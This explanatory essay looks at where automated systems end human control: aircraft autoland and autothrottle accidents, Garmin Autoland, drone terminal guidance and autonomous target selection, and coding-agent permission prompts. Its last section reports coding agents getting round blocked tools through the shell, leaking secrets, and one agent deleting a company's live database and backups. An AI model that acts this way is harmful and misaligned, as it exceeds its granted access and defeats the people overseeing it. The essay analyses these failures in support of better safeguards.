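The crew had several cues. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the safety pilot, a third pilot there to observe, mentioned the altimeter fault. Both main displays showed the word RETARD, the name of the throttle mode. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading began to flash. The nose was far too high. Nobody reacted until the control column shook to warn of a *stall*, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The shaking began 24 seconds after the speed dropped below 144 knots and about a minute and a half after the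 engines went to idle, according to AeroSafety World's timeline.

Some of these cues were harder to interpret at the time than they seem in hindsight. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide slope, so it needed to lose height and speed, and the pilots would have expected the engines to be idle at first. The manuals did not explain that a faulty altimeter could affect the throttle. The captain was also training the first officer, and the crew were still working through the landing checklist below 1,000 feet, even though their airline's rules required a go-around at that point.

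When the stall warning sounded, the crew still had time to recover. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, which apparently interrupted him. The autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning, but the aircraft had already stalled at about 350 feet. This was a handover failure involving both pilots and the autothrottle, on top of the false opening.

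Boeing knew that this could happen. In 2004 its safety board discussed two flights on which a negative altimeter reading had triggered the same throttle mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It ran a statistical analysis and simulator tests and concluded there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. The crews of those two flights did, and the fault was rare among the roughly 13,000 reports Boeing received each year about this family of aircraft. But many crews never reported the fault, so the statistics understated how often it happened, and Boeing's conclusion depended on crews reliably paying attention.

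The Safety Board blamed a combination of circumstances, including the crew's failure to monitor speed. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the same inquiry, puts more emphasis on the machine. He treats the crash as an "automation surprise" and links it to the faulty mental models that pilots take from their training. The two accounts are compatible, because pilots who understood the link between altimeter and throttle would have had a reason to watch the speed. The Board also recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning.

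### The Munich excursion

On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 with 147 passengers ran off the runway at Munich after an automatic landing. It rolled through the grass on the left, swung back across the runway and stopped in the grass on the right. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was to crops.

Fog had cleared during the morning. With visibility of 2 kilometres and a cloud base of 300 feet, the airport was back to Category I operations and controllers no longer kept the beam clear. The airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in such weather, and the crew chose one without telling the controller. He was working through a queue of delayed departures and let a smaller jet take off ahead of the 777. He had spaced the two aircraft correctly for a manual landing. Air traffic control told the BFU that he would have held the smaller jet back if he had known the 777 was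 landing automatically.

As the 777 crossed the threshold at Munich, the departing jet was in front of the localizer antenna and distorted the beam. All three receivers on the 777 picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them revealed no fault. The disturbance was also too brief for the monitors on the ground to catch. Redundancy protects only against faults that affect one channel at a time. The fault at Amsterdam was of that kind, since the two altimeters disagreed, but the autothrottle did not compare them.

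The autopilot was outside its operating envelope from the start, because the envelope requires a protected beam. The crew could have known this before the descent, since the weather category meant that controllers were not protecting the beam. Their manuals also warned of sudden movements close to the ground and instructed them to guard the controls and be ready to disconnect the autopilot. There was no visible sign of a problem until the beam began to drift steadily when the aircraft was about 30 feet up, six seconds before the left wheels touched the runway.

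The captain had prepared for trouble, but he chose the wrong way to abort the landing. He apparently pressed the go-around button just as the left wheels touched down. The system disables that mode once it senses the aircraft is on the ground, so nothing happened. He then pushed the right rudder pedal, which had no effect while the autopilot was still steering. The aircraft left the runway about seven seconds after touchdown. The autopilot disconnected three seconds later, after both pilots had pushed hard on the pedals, and their full rudder then swung the aircraft about 40 degrees to the right.

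The pilots could have taken over the steering at once by pressing the disconnect switch on the control column. EASA's current rules require an automatic go-around to be available down to touchdown and to stay engaged if the wheels then hit the ground, but a button pressed at the instant of contact is at the limit of what that requirement covers. It is hard to choose in a second or two between an abort that works in the air and a different one that works on the ground. The airline later added simulator training for beam deviations below 50 feet and for go-arounds after touchdown.

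A single radio call would probably have prevented the event, and the BFU wanted such a call to become standard worldwide. Australia has a version of this. According to its transport safety investigator, the ATSB, a controller who hears that a crew plan an automatic landing replies either that the critical area is not protected or that low-visibility procedures are in force, so the crew know whether they are within the conditions the system was designed for.

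### When the machine chooses the airport

Garmin's emergency system, Autoland, is for small aircraft, many of which fly with a single pilot. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a red button. It can also start itself if the cabin loses pressure or the system detects that the pilot has stopped responding. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, it then selects an airport based on weather, fuel, runway length and terrain. It flies there, transmits radio messages, lands, stops on the centreline and shuts down the engines.

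Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the fullest account, relying largely on a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Two pilots were flying an empty Beechcraft King Air B200 out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically because the cabin pressure had fallen below a preset limit. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, where the aircraft landed safely 36 minutes after take-off.

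Both pilots were conscious throughout and could have switched the system off, but they let it continue and watched it, ready to take over. The operator said they did this because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained pressure loss and the system's "all-or-nothing" design.

Meanwhile the aircraft automatically broadcast by radio that there was "pilot incapacitation" and that it would make an emergency landing in 19 minutes. People on the ground had little reason to doubt it. The trade site AVweb first reported the event under the headline *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* and later corrected the story. The pilots' association AOPA reported that two people left the aircraft on their own and nobody needed medical treatment.

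By the operator's account, the cabin had lost pressure, so the sensor behind the opening condition was right, unlike the one at Amsterdam. The mistake was to infer from the low pressure that the pilots were unconscious, and the message broadcast this as fact. It would have been accurate to report only that the cabin had lost pressure and the system was flying the aircraft, and to leave controllers to find out about the crew.

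A system that starts too readily may still be the right design. Suppose failing to take over from unconscious pilots is 1,000 times as bad as making an unnecessary diversion. The system should then start whenever the chance of incapacitation is above about 0.1%, even though nearly all activations at that threshold would be false alarms. This works only if conscious pilots can easily cancel. A false activation is also more disruptive than one by Auto GCAS on the F-16, because the plane diverts, the airport clears a runway and fire engines turn out.

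Choosing the airport is a larger change, because Autoland takes over part of setting the goal from the crew. It uses criteria that Garmin's engineers wrote long before the flight. For a passenger beside an unconscious pilot, this is plainly better than no choice at all. It also makes the reachable set much larger, since the phase can end at any suitable airport within range, including one where nobody has prepared for the aircraft. The radio messages partly make up for this by giving controllers time to clear the way, so it matters that the messages are accurate.

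The all-or-nothing design limits the choices of a conscious crew. The King Air's pilots could accept the automatic descent, the airport and the landing together, or refuse them all and fly by hand through icy cloud over mountains. They could not keep the automatic descent and pick a different runway. According to the operator, the pilots were still in control because they considered the alternatives and could have intervened, but the system had already chosen the plan they were judging.

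One landing is little evidence of reliability, and this one did not test the system's main purpose, which is to land an aircraft when nobody aboard can fly it. There is also little independent evidence about what happened. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) notes that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to manage without cabin pressure, which is consistent with the operator's account. According to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said that it was investigating and that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board said only that it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published findings since, so it remains unclear why the cabin lost pressure and how much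 the system limited the pilots' attempts to tell controllers that they were awake.

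## When does terminal guidance become target selection?

Garmin's Autoland sets part of the goal itself when it selects an airport, and an attack drone can similarly take over the choice of target. In terminal guidance, a person picks out a vehicle and the drone steers to it. With different software on the same small computer, the drone can itself search for a vehicle to attack. Both drones may fly their last minute without a radio link, and someone watching from the ground could not tell them apart.

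### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail near the target, because the drone is flying low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and the defenders' jammers are close by. A pilot who loses the picture in the last few hundred metres will probably miss.

In terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, and software on the drone stores what the marked part of the image looks like. In each new frame, the software finds the part that matches best, and the drone steers towards it. The pilot can move the marker or cancel for as long as the link to the drone lasts.

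A basic tracker follows a pattern in the image without identifying what the pattern shows. It would follow a haystack as readily as a tank, so the target depends on what the pilot marked.

The distance at which a pilot can mark a target determines how long the autonomous phase lasts. Makers advertise lock ranges of about 500 metres to 2 kilometres, but haze, a small target or a cheap camera will shorten them. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and 2 kilometres in 80.

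Reported hit rates show why armies want the technology. *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets* (Reuters, 2024) gives figures from Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology. He put the hit rate of most units' piloted drones at 30% to 50% and falling because of jamming, with new pilots as low as 10%, and predicted about 80% with AI guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit needs about seven drones on average for one hit at a 15% hit rate, and one or two at 75%. None of these figures comes from a published trial, and Makarchuk's programme promotes such systems. Units may also give the better drones to their better pilots, which would exaggerate the effect of the software.

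### What can go wrong after the lock

The tracker can switch to another object. A truck appears ten times as wide at 50 metres as at 500, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture of the target. Each update can include some of the background or part of a car passing in front. After several updates, the stored picture may show the car instead of the truck. The software will then find a good match with the wrong vehicle, so a rule that ends the attack when the match is poor would not help.

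Designers can add a second program that recognises types of object and checks that the drone is still following a truck. The program detects when the drone switches from a truck to a bush, but not when it switches from one truck to a similar one. It also gives the drone most of what it would need to find trucks by itself, so making terminal guidance safer in this way brings the weapon closer to selecting targets.

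The scene can also change while the tracker works perfectly, and a longer lock range allows more time for this to happen. Someone walking at normal speed covers about 28 metres in 20 seconds and 112 metres in 80. A civilian who was a street away when the pilot marked the vehicle could be standing beside it at impact, or the crew could have climbed out to surrender. The pilot's decision was sound for the scene on the screen at the time, but the drone would be carrying it out after the scene had changed.

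The pilot can steer the drone away only while the link is up. After that, only conditions built into the drone can end the autonomous phase, such as a time limit, a map boundary or a lost match with the target. None of these would stop the drone because a child was on the road. Even after a successful abort, the armed drone has to come down somewhere. But a jammed drone without terminal guidance also comes down with nobody steering it, so the lock can make the last seconds more predictable even though it makes them impossible to stop.

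### The US definitions

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

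The Directive lists terminal guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have. The weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the shot. The operator must still decide which targets or groups to attack.

The label affects whether a weapon needs senior review. An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous ones, chiefly operator-supervised defences that protect against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although people often describe it as a ban.

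The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage. A drone whose tracker jumps to the wrong car is still semi-autonomous, and the strike counts as an "unintended engagement", which designers must make acceptably rare. The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles that look for their target only after launch. For these, the Directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets the operator selected. Whether such a missile is semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore depends partly on how a crew uses it, so it can't be classified by inspecting the hardware alone.

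Every weapon under the Directive must also keep its attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it can only end the attack.

### A tank formation that scatters

The Directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, tests this definition with a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

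Just Security considers the answer uncertain, and suggests that searching would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgement. It takes the Directive's examples to imply, tentatively, that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad a group. The glossary is firmer, and excludes both a general class of targets and a specific type, such as one model of tank. A drone that attacks any tank of the right model has therefore selected its own target, even if the commander had ten particular tanks in mind.

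Whether the drones are still attacking the group the commander chose depends on how likely it is that a tank they find is one of the ten. Suppose the area contains one other vehicle per 100 square kilometres that the software would accept as a match. If the ten tanks are still together in one square kilometre, the chance that a match is the wrong vehicle is about 0.1%. If they can drive off in any direction at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within about 20 square kilometres after 5 minutes, and the chance rises to about 2%. After 20 minutes the area is 314 square kilometres, which would contain about three other matching vehicles, and nearly one match in four would be wrong.

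The Directive's treatment of fire-and-forget missiles similarly depends on the probability that only selected targets are in view. But it sets no threshold, so a commander can't tell from it whether 2% is acceptable and 24% is not. A designer could set one by giving the drones a time limit on the group, calculated from how fast the targets can move. When the limit runs out, the drones would turn back or ask for a new decision.

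### From one object to a class of objects

A person's choice of target can be more or less specific. In the most specific case, the person marks one object. In a less specific case, the person names a group and the machine decides which member to attack. In the least specific case, the person draws an area and names a class of object, and the machine decides whether anything in the area is a target.

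| What the person fixes | What the machine decides | Examples | Likely US label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marked object | How to reach it | Lock-on drones in Ukraine | Semi-autonomous |
| A particular group | Which member to attack, and when | Operation Spiderweb, as reported | Semi-autonomous |
| A site | Which object at the site to hit | Russian Molniya drones, as reported | Unclear |
| A class of object, usually within an area | Whether there is a target, which one, and when | Harpy, the Swedish test, the V2U as reported | Autonomous |

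Most drones with machine vision are in the first row. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until now both sides in Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could continue after losing the signal, and their software could identify and rank targets. Aircraft parked on an airfield make an unusually clear group because they are all in one place and can't scatter before a drone arrives.

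On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians during an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmes such a drone to fly to a site, and that the drone then picks out an object there that it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The investigators said the code they examined showed what the drone could recognise and attack.

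The machine selected the target if the target was the propane tank, but if the target was the petrol station, the machine chose only where on it to hit. The Directive defines "target selection" but not "target", so it does not settle which of the two was the target. The machine's choice also may not have caused the deaths. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same investigation, says the drone hit a wall on its way to the station and the wreckage killed the three. A person had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and that decision would have endangered civilians whoever chose the exact point of impact. The evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones.

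The Israeli Harpy has fit the last row of the table since the early 1990s. It is a *loitering munition*, a weapon that flies around until it finds something to attack, and it homes in on enemy radar. Few civilian objects give off a signal like that of an air-defence radar, so its class of targets is narrow and easy to recognise. But the signal gives no information about what is next to the radar. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025 according to Just Security, can reportedly find, select and attack targets with its own sensors and software. Its targets are harder to recognise, because many civilian vehicles look like military ones. Public accounts do not establish what limits its search.

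In a Swedish test in January 2026, people set a drone's mission and limits and pressed the start button. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the limits included a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Ranking targets by value is part of goal-setting, and here someone had written the order of value into the software beforehand. One strike on a test range is not much evidence about how the drone would behave in a town or on a battlefield full of wrecks.

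The number of objects the software has to classify rises steeply along this sequence. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second scans a strip 400 metres wide for ten minutes. It covers 6 square kilometres and, at 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, scans 120 of them. If the software misclassifies 1% of civilian vehicles as military, with each error independent of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is about 70%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 11%. With a marked target, the software does not have to classify any of the 120. A pilot searching the same video would make mistakes too, but would usually have more information about where the enemy was.

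The US labels do not show whether anyone can stop the weapon. In the Swedish test, the drone selected its own target, but a pilot stood by with a working link throughout and could have called it off. A lock-on drone that has lost its link counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call it off. The Molniya selects its own target and, because it has no antenna, cannot be called off either.

### Limits in the weapon and limits in policy

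Some weapons could select their own targets but do not, because their users have decided against it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator who can step in. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. The drone is thus reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

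A policy limit has little effect on the reachable set, because the Altius could still attack a target without approval if someone changed a setting or an order, or if the approval software failed. A commander who is losing a battle has a strong reason to change the order. Outsiders also cannot check the limit by examining the weapon. There is a dispute about human control of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a United Nations report linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya. The manufacturer says a person carries out its precision strikes, while some analysts believe it attacked in Libya without a link to an operator.

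A limit built into the weapon does not depend on people continuing to respect it. A drone with only a basic tracker cannot search for tanks, because it has no program that recognises them. A drone that cannot arm its explosive until someone marks a target is almost as restricted, as long as the lock is hard to bypass.

Most such limits are in software, though, and armies want software they can change quickly. The Directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be rapidly reprogrammed, partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. This also makes it easier to remove a limit. The Directive has two safeguards against that, both of them policy rules. It requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, targets or setting take an autonomous weapon well outside what officials approved, and it bars commanders from using or modifying a semi-autonomous weapon as an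 autonomous one without specific approval.

There are still reasons to prefer a policy limit to a permanent lock. A ship's crew might need a person to approve each shot in a busy strait but need automatic fire when twenty missiles are approaching, and a permanent lock would prevent the automatic fire. Policy can also draw distinctions that are hard to write as code, such as which villages people have left. But a government misleads when it offers a policy limit as proof of what a weapon cannot do.

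Whether a drone stays limited to terminal guidance also depends on who controls its software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could still deliver a drone that cannot select targets, but it could not keep a remote switch to enforce that limit after the sale.

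### Why the phase gets longer

At first, jamming only forces the pilot to lock onto the target from further away. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, the pilot can lock on at 500. If stronger jammers cut the link at 3 kilometres, the pilot loses the picture before any target is visible, and the tracker has nothing to follow. The drone then has to fly to fixed coordinates, which works against a building, or find the target itself. In the second case, the autonomous phase includes target selection as well as terminal guidance.

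Another way to counter jamming is to use a drone that unspools optical fibre behind it and sends its video through the fibre. This keeps the pilot in control until impact. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it is an alternative to autonomy but not a complete replacement.

A shortage of operators also creates pressure to leave more of the target selection to the drones. In January 2026, the software company Auterion had one operator direct three armed drones against three separate targets at a range in Florida, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which relied on the company's own account. One person can plausibly assess three targets with care. But if 30 drones arrive together, each with its own target, and each target takes ten seconds to judge, the operator needs five minutes, several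 times longer than the final approach lasts. The drones then have to wait or attack based on old decisions, or the operator has to approve groups of targets instead of single ones.

The equipment is no longer much of an obstacle, since the computers in the Molniya drones cost a few hundred dollars. The US is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems at scale. That mission doesn't require removing people from target selection, but the command will have many more drones than pilots.

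### Would machine selection harm fewer civilians?

The military case for longer autonomous phases is partly that an army unable to use drones under jamming will often use artillery instead. An unguided shell has no camera and cannot turn back, so a drone that attacks only what it recognises as a tank has an extra check. A pilot may be exhausted, frightened or angry and has seconds to interpret a flickering picture, while software does not tire and can record the image that led to each attack. Longer phases also let operators work further from the front, where fewer of them die.

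Speed matters most in defence, where people may be too slow to approve each shot against a mass of incoming missiles. For this reason, the US Directive exempts some supervised defences from its senior review. Another argument for autonomy is that a country that holds back could lose to one that does not. The White House memorandum claims that rivals use autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also presents AI as a way to make operations precise and reduce harm to civilians.

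Critics reply that recognising an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not lawful. A program may correctly identify a truck without detecting the family riding in the back, or a soldier without recognising that he is trying to surrender. These legal judgements depend on context that changes from minute to minute, and a general target profile leaves most of it out.

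The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, pointed out in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This makes it hard for the user to make the legal judgement and for a court to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Just Security raises the same difficulty about the scattered tanks, since it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible for an unlawful strike. A software error can also do more damage than a pilot's mistake with a single drone, because every drone that carries the faulty program can make the same error.

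Some critics object even to accurate machines because they think a person should bear the moral weight of each decision to kill. Better hit rates do not resolve that objection. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that some experts consider autonomous weapons safer. Hit rates are relevant to that claim, but testing it would require comparing machines and pilots on the same kinds of target, in places where civilians are present, and counting wrongful attacks as well as hits. The Ukrainian hit rates measure only whether a drone reached the target a person had chosen, so they support terminal guidance but provide almost no evidence about machine selection.

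The two sides come closest to agreeing about a weapon like the Harpy when it attacks radars for half an hour over open sea or an empty stretch of front, and they disagree most about a drone that looks for people in a town.

### The rules under discussion

The ICRC's proposal reflects this difference between cases. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, and could be used only where no civilians are present. The proposal would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

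These limits reduce the number of objects the weapon can reach. For the drone that sees 120 civilian vehicles, cutting the search from ten minutes to one reduces the number of vehicles to 12 and the chance of a mistake from about 70% to 11%. Keeping the drone away from civilian traffic reduces that chance to almost zero. The demand for supervision is harder to meet because armies want these weapons mainly for places where the link to the operator fails, and a drone without an antenna cannot be supervised once launched.

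In the United States, the presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum leaves the direction of the change open, calling for both faster adoption of AI and systems that "respect the chain of command". Just Security wants the update to settle how tightly bounded a target group must be. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon to include software that selects targets before launch, which would cover the AI systems that recommend targets to commanders.

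A Senate committee approved its own rules on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would write the Directive's review process into law and explain what the Directive's undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on wrongful attacks.

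The same text calls on the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is plainly not meant to slow adoption. Its rules would also need enforcement, and the Pentagon had asked to cut the budget of the office in charge of realistic testing by two-thirds. Much of the rule's effect on terminal guidance depends on how strictly the requirement for a way to intervene is read. A strict reading would rule out a drone that attacks after losing its link, though under a looser one it might be enough that the pilot could have cancelled before the link failed. Congress was still weighing what to put in the defence bill in early December, as The Washington Sun (December 2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

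International talks have moved more slowly. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, and disagreements over how to define them were among the obstacles. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

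The drafters will have to decide where on the sequence their definition begins. If the definition covers only weapons that search an area for a class of object, a government could avoid the rules by describing a scattered formation as a group that a commander had already selected. If it covers every weapon that finishes an attack without a link to an operator, it will include the lock-on drones that Ukraine and Russia already use in large numbers, and few armies at war would accept that.

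## What does approving a single tool call limit?

Someone who approves a tool call chooses one particular action. The tool, the account it runs under and any other programs it starts determine what that action can change.

### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in a project folder and asks why a test is failing. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the steps that follow, which are much the same in the six coding agents they compare:

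1. The harness sends the request to the language model, along with a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it names the shell, which runs text commands on the computer, and supplies the command `npm test`.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the programmer.
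4. If the answer is yes, the harness runs the command on the programmer's own computer, with the programmer's own access rights.
5. The harness gives the result to the model, which writes another call or a final answer.

A *turn* lasts from the request until the agent stops, and it can contain many calls. The permission check in step 3 is a person's last chance to stop a call before it starts.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the product's documentation, shows what the programmer sees at that point. The prompt displays the command and a short description, "Run the test suite". The programmer can approve it once, approve it and not be asked again about `npm test` commands, switch to automated checking, or refuse. The second choice saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same code repository. After that, the phase opens whenever the agent writes a matching command,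 without a person deciding each time.

The programmer can also change what needs approval by choosing a permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and a few other actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common commands for moving and copying files |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated check approves |
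| Auto | Everything that passes an automated check |
| Don't ask | Reading and tools the user approved in advance; the harness refuses nearly everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

### What one call can reach

Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, so even manual mode allows it inside the project folder. But the read can't be undone. The file's contents become part of the model's input, and if they include a password, a later call can send the password elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 cases in which agents misused files, counting both incidents and demonstrated attacks, and 17% of the cases involved leaked secrets.

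Sending an email is also a single call, and nobody can undo it. But the email is easy to judge in advance, because the approval prompt can show the recipient and the full text.

A shell command is often harder to judge than an email, because its text may reveal little about its effects. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent running `cargo build`, which compiles a program, in a project that relies on a malicious component. The build could alter the shell's settings and read the private key the programmer uses to log in to servers, but the person approving the command would see only the name of an ordinary build tool. In one real case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory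 instead.

The permissions of the account that runs a tool call can matter more than the command itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine task in a test environment at the company PocketOS. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data.

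### Why permission to run Python is permission to run anything

The `python` command runs any Python program, which can delete files, send data over the internet or start other commands. If a user blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but allows every command that starts with `python`, the AI can still delete files using Python's own instruction for it. The same is true of `node`, which runs JavaScript.

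Even the rule for `npm test` allows more than it appears to, because the command runs whatever the project's settings file defines as the test. An agent that can edit that file can change what the approved command does.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing Python or a similar interpreter, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

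Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or turned off approval prompts for a shell command. That figure includes both people who waived prompts for one harmless command and people who switched them all off. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is less ambiguous.

Refusing a call can limit the agent as little as approving one. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the shell provided a way around restrictions on the agent's other tools. For example, if the harness blocked the file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent could display it with a shell command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out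 a whole approach.

Letting users write more careful rules may not be enough to stop overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people wrote in plain language about the consequences they wanted to prevent. Salerno and colleagues summarise the experiment, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

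### Making the call itself narrow

A *sandbox* restricts the files and network connections a command can use, regardless of the command's wording, so it is more dependable than a filter that looks for dangerous words. An agent working on a copy of a project, with no passwords and no network, can affect little outside that copy even if it can run any Python program.

Ordinary work often needs more access than a sandbox allows. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Of the six coding agents they compared, two used a sandbox by default, three offered one as an option and one had none. The two with a default sandbox could ask the user to rerun a failed command outside it, so the limit again depended on the user's approval. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction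 Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration.

*Typed actions* replace open-ended commands with something like a form. In the system that *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* describes, the agent can change a company's customer database only by choosing an action, such as "create client", from a list and filling in named fields. Before anything changes, the software checks that the user has permission and that the fields are valid. If a user asks the agent to update John's phone number and there are three clients called John, the software lists all three and waits for the user to choose.

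In the paper's test, the constrained agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and the unconstrained one completed 17. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in a test copy of a real business application. The tasks came in seven groups, most of them designed to provoke a particular failure, such as acting on incomplete details or without permission. The unconstrained agent was the same system with permission filtering, input checks and confirmation prompts switched off, but the application's own access controls stayed on.

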